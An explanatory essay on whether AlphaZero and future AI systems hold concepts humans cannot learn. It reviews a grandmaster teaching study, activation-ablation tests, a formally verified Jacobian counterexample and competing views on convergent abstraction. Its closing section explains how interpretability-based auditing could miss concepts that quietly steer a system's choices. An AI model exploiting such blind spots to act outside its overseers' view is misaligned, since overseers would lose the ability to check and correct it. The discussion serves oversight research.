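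About six of those candidates would be concepts that people could have learned with more luck or better lessons. If two more grandmasters tried to learn each one, and each again had a 60% chance of learning a learnable concept, about nine candidates would remain unlearned, seven of them alien. Without any alien concepts, only about two would remain. The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, so each grandmaster would need a different lesson. Otherwise, one bad lesson could cause all three failures.

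Schut and colleagues expect that players with unlimited time might gain deeper insights. They also propose an interactive version, in which a player tries a move of their own and AlphaZero replies, so that the player can find out why AlphaZero rejected it. If a grandmaster still couldn't learn a concept after weeks of this, poor teaching would be a much less convincing explanation.

The chess study has five concepts of roughly the right kind: all 13 had passed the student filter, but these five showed no improvement with a grandmaster. However, each concept was tested with only four puzzles before teaching and four after, too few to draw any conclusion about it. If the grandmasters had learned all 13 equally well, and their chance of solving a puzzle had risen from 25% to 47% for each concept, the score for any single concept would still fail to rise 38% of the time. Luck alone would therefore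 leave about five concepts without an improvement (13 × 0.38 ≈ 4.9), which matches the study.

With 40 puzzles in each phase, only about one learned concept in 40 would show no improvement. At ten minutes a puzzle, each concept would take more than 13 hours of a top grandmaster's time. Asking players only to recognise the concept would be quicker.

The one failure that Schut describes in detail also gives little reason to think the concept was alien. The concept was about giving up material for space, which any strong player can put into words. It would be alien only if AlphaZero's valuation of that space couldn't be taught, and one grandmaster's failure to learn it in an hour of study is very weak evidence for that.

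### Evidence that needs no human pupil

A failed lesson would mean more if researchers already knew that AlphaZero uses the concept. They can test whether it does by changing AlphaZero's activations, as Schut did for labelled themes. The same approach would work for a concept that nobody understands.

One way is to remove the concept. If z is a position's activations and v the concept vector, then

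z′ = z − (v · z / v · v) v

has a score of exactly zero for the concept and is otherwise unchanged. With v = (0.5, 0) and z = (4, 1), for example, z′ is (0, 1). Researchers could make this change throughout a game and have the altered AlphaZero play the intact one, starting from the concept's prototypes. If 60% of games were drawn, the standard error of the average score over 1,000 games would be about 0.01. A score of 0.47 for the altered version would then be three standard errors below an even result, and would correspond to a loss of about 21 Elo points.

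Removing almost any direction might damage a network a little, so the researchers would also have to remove random directions along which the network's activations vary about as much from position to position. If removing the concept did clearly more harm than removing those, AlphaZero must be using the concept's direction. The direction could still represent a blend of several ideas, or an idea that players already have. But it would be a strong candidate for an alien concept if an AI student could learn it from examples and several well-taught grandmasters couldn't.

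In mathematics, a computer-checked proof can establish that a result is correct before anyone understands it. A recent example is the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about maps that use polynomials to turn several numbers into equally many new ones. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches or shrinks space near a point. If the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map sends different inputs to different outputs as long as the inputs are close enough together. The conjecture was that the map then does this for any two different inputs, however far apart.

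On 20 July 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a map in three dimensions that breaks this rule. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) verified the map with the proof checker Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They report that the announcement credited the AI system Claude Fable with work leading to the map. Verifications using Lean, another proof checker, appeared on the day of the announcement.

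The map's determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends three different inputs to (−1/4, 0, 0):

(0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2)

Anyone can check this by hand. For example, the third output is 2x − 3x²y − x³z, which for the second input is 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0.

### Checking a result and understanding it

This does not explain why such a map exists. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao says that the verification is extremely quick, but that the construction looks like "a massive miracle" when presented this way. For a typical map of this degree to have a constant determinant, about 1,300 coefficients would have to cancel exactly, but the map's three formulas have at most 360 coefficients in total. Tao concludes that brute force was very unlikely to find it.

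Other mathematicians had already found a geometric explanation, and Tao rewrote it so that as few steps as possible looked miraculous. The map turns out to be multiplication in disguise. It takes a linear polynomial and a quadratic one and multiplies them to get a cubic. The cubic (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3), for example, can come from three different pairs:

- t − 1 and (t − 2)(t − 3)
- t − 2 and (t − 1)(t − 3)
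- t − 3 and (t − 1)(t − 2)

Three inputs therefore give the same output, and the map can't be reversed overall. But it can be reversed locally. If the linear polynomial's root is well separated from the roots of the quadratic, a small change to either polynomial moves the roots only slightly, so it remains clear which root came from which polynomial. (A scaling condition removes the freedom to double one factor and halve the other.)

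The remaining difficulty is that these pairs form a curved space, whereas the conjecture is about ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao shows by calculation that one slice of the curved space can be straightened into ordinary space, but admits to having no completely satisfactory geometric explanation of why.

The result was certain before most mathematicians understood it, and one of the best of them can confirm one step but still cannot fully explain it. Anyone who accepted machine discoveries only after people had learned the ideas behind them would have had to wait to accept a result that was already proved.

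But the counterexample isn't evidence of an alien concept, because within a day Tao could explain most of it in terms of factoring cubics, which mathematicians have done for centuries. The proof also doesn't show what guided Claude Fable to the map. A proof checker establishes that a statement is true, but a search could reach a true statement without using any concept that applies elsewhere. Similarly, confirming that AlphaZero's chess move wins doesn't show whether AlphaZero chose it because of a general idea or because it calculated far enough ahead.

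### What the selection doesn't spoil

Selecting teachable concepts doesn't weaken the more modest claim that people can learn some machine-only knowledge. One success is enough to support that claim, so it makes sense for the researchers to look where success is likely. The difficulty for the chess study is establishing that the grandmasters learned something new to humanity, and choosing teachable concepts doesn't make that harder.

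Schut and colleagues also did this work to help people learn the principles on which AI systems act, and so add to human knowledge. A concept that no person can learn is useless for that purpose. And if Davidson is right that we could never have grounds for attributing such concepts to anyone, the test has excluded nothing.

These replies work for conclusions about the concepts that people learned, but not for estimates of what fraction of AlphaZero's knowledge humans could learn, or for predictions from this result about how understandable stronger systems will be.

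### Will stronger systems have more alien concepts?

How much a test of human learning leaves out depends on how common alien concepts are. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub, 2019) summarises one view on this, held by Olah, a researcher who studies the inner workings of neural networks. Olah confirmed in the comments that the summary was accurate.

In Olah's view, very simple models are easy to understand. Somewhat larger ones are harder because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and use confused approximations instead. More capable models have clearer concepts, so they become easier to understand again until they reach roughly human level. Beyond that point, according to *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, they move towards "still crisp but now quite alien concepts".

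"Alien" is weaker here than in the definition used so far. Asked about AlphaGo Zero, a self-taught predecessor of AlphaZero that played Go, Olah replied that it must have abstractions that human players lack, but called this "wild speculation". Olah hoped that people could still learn them with effort, and expected later systems to have extremely useful abstractions that would take more and more effort to understand. On this view, the grandmaster test would gradually stop working as systems improved, with no sharp boundary between concepts it could and couldn't detect. The time needed to learn a system's concepts might rise from five hours for one system to more than five months for the next.

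Daniel Filan, another researcher, doubted the evidence when reviewing the post. Much of it came from image classifiers, where the stronger network InceptionV1 has clearer concepts than the older AlexNet. Filan pointed out that when researchers search freely for the image that most activates a unit in such a network, they often get something bizarre, so they may not know what the unit represents. Filan also noted that a concept can be easy to understand but hard to extract. People easily understand their own concepts, for example, but neuroscientists can't identify those concepts from the brain's wiring.

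The opposing view is the natural abstraction hypothesis. John Wentworth uses "abstraction" to mean a summary of the information about one part of the world that matters far away from it. For example, the temperature of a gas may matter across the room, while the positions of all its molecules do not. The hypothesis is that most human concepts are summaries of this kind, and that a wide range of minds and machines will converge on approximately the same ones. In chess, a weak pawn structure might be such a summary, because it still matters 30 moves later, unlike most other details of the position.

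Even if the hypothesis is true, it doesn't rule out alien concepts. Most human concepts could be natural even if humans have found only some of the natural ones. A stronger system might then share all our concepts and have many more, some of them too complicated for us.

The post *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* proposes a middle view, that different learners may arrive at the same concept only if they share enough of their structure, training and surroundings. Similarly, sharks and dolphins evolved similar shapes because both had to swim fast and both have a spine, while squid, which have no spine, hunt in the same water with quite different bodies.

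The post's main example is image recognition. A standard classifier labels apples as people do until someone adds faint, carefully chosen noise, and then it labels an apple a toaster with high confidence. Its concept of an apple matches ours on ordinary photographs and differs elsewhere. Fort and colleagues trained classifiers on several resolutions of each image at once, and the resulting concepts were much closer to human ones. To make such a classifier mistake a cloud for a mountain, an attacker has to add a dark outline and make the white parts look like snow, which also makes the picture look more like a mountain to us. Changing how the classifiers received images made their concepts less alien, so alienness can't depend on strength alone.

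### What recent results show

Evidence from vision supports convergence. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization* (2026) reports that as vision models get better at classifying images, their internal representations become more similar to one another and to activity in the human visual cortex. But evolution has made people very good at seeing, so models that get better at it might well come to resemble us. It is less clear that the same would hold for a game that even the best humans play far from perfectly.

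*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) compares how language models and vision models represent the same scenes. Language models that scored higher on ARC, a test of factual and common-sense knowledge, matched the vision models more closely, with a correlation of 0.73. Scores on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, showed no significant correlation. Representations may therefore converge most for concepts tied to the everyday world, and chess seems closer to mathematics than to everyday objects. But vision models can't be expected to represent much arithmetic, so the result doesn't show that the language models' mathematical concepts differ from ours.

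Training can also make a system less like people as it improves. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports that language models trained only to predict text have behaved more like people with each generation. The further training that turns them into assistants makes them behave less like people, and this effect is growing. In the Qwen family of models, its average effect size (d) rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Both figures are small, and they describe behaviour, which can change without any change in concepts.

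The chess evidence is mixed. AlphaZero learned many human concepts without seeing a human game, which favours convergence. But *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* found that in a network that plays at grandmaster level, human concepts could be detected with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers but only 50–65% in the deeper ones. The paper describes this as a drift "toward alien representations". A less dramatic explanation is that the deeper layers prepare the choice of a move and discard information that is no longer needed. Superhuman strength can't explain the drift, since this network plays only about as well as the best humans.

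None of these results shows how many superhuman concepts people could learn. The grandmaster test doesn't either, because both Olah's view and the natural abstraction hypothesis allow for some new concepts that people can learn. A better test would take a series of AlphaZero checkpoints, from about human strength upwards, and find the concepts that matter most to each one's play, without first selecting for teachability. Researchers would then try to teach all of these concepts to the same pool of experts, with the same amount of instruction. Under Olah's view, experts would fail to learn a larger share of the concepts from stronger checkpoints, whereas under strong convergence that share would change little.

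### What an overseer could miss

The answer matters to anyone who hopes to supervise an AI system by understanding its concepts. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes auditing, in which people check that a network has learned the right things before they use it. An overseer who relies only on concepts that people can learn would audit only part of the network, and might not know how large that part is.

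Suppose a system chooses between plans by adding up their scores on three concepts, and the overseer understands only two of them, cost and safety. If the system picks a plan that looks worse on both, the overseer will notice the problem. But suppose two plans each score 5 on cost and safety together, and the third concept adds 2 to one plan and nothing to the other. The system will always choose the plan that scores 7, and the choice will look arbitrary to the overseer. Over thousands of such choices, a concept that nobody understands could have a large cumulative effect on what the system does without any single decision looking suspicious.

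A concept that people have only partly learned could be more dangerous than one they have not learned at all, because it gives false confidence. An overseer might learn a machine's concept well enough to match the machine's judgments in every test case, as people and standard classifiers agree about apples. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* raises this worry about a machine's concept of goodness. If that concept matches ours only in ordinary cases, a system that searches hard for the plan with the highest score could choose one on which the two concepts differ.

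Overseers can reduce the risk by testing directions that experts failed to learn instead of treating them as noise. If removing a direction changes what the system does, they can record it as something the system relies on but nobody has checked. They can then add up how much of the system's behaviour depends on such directions.

Hubinger suggests another remedy, an "amplified" overseer, such as a person assisted by AI systems. Interpretability may appear to decline above human level only because the overseer is human, and an amplified overseer might keep up. An AI assistant could learn the alien concept and warn the person when that concept was affecting a decision. The person would have to trust warnings they couldn't fully understand, but they could at least test the assistant by having it predict the system's choices between plans that look equally good to a human.
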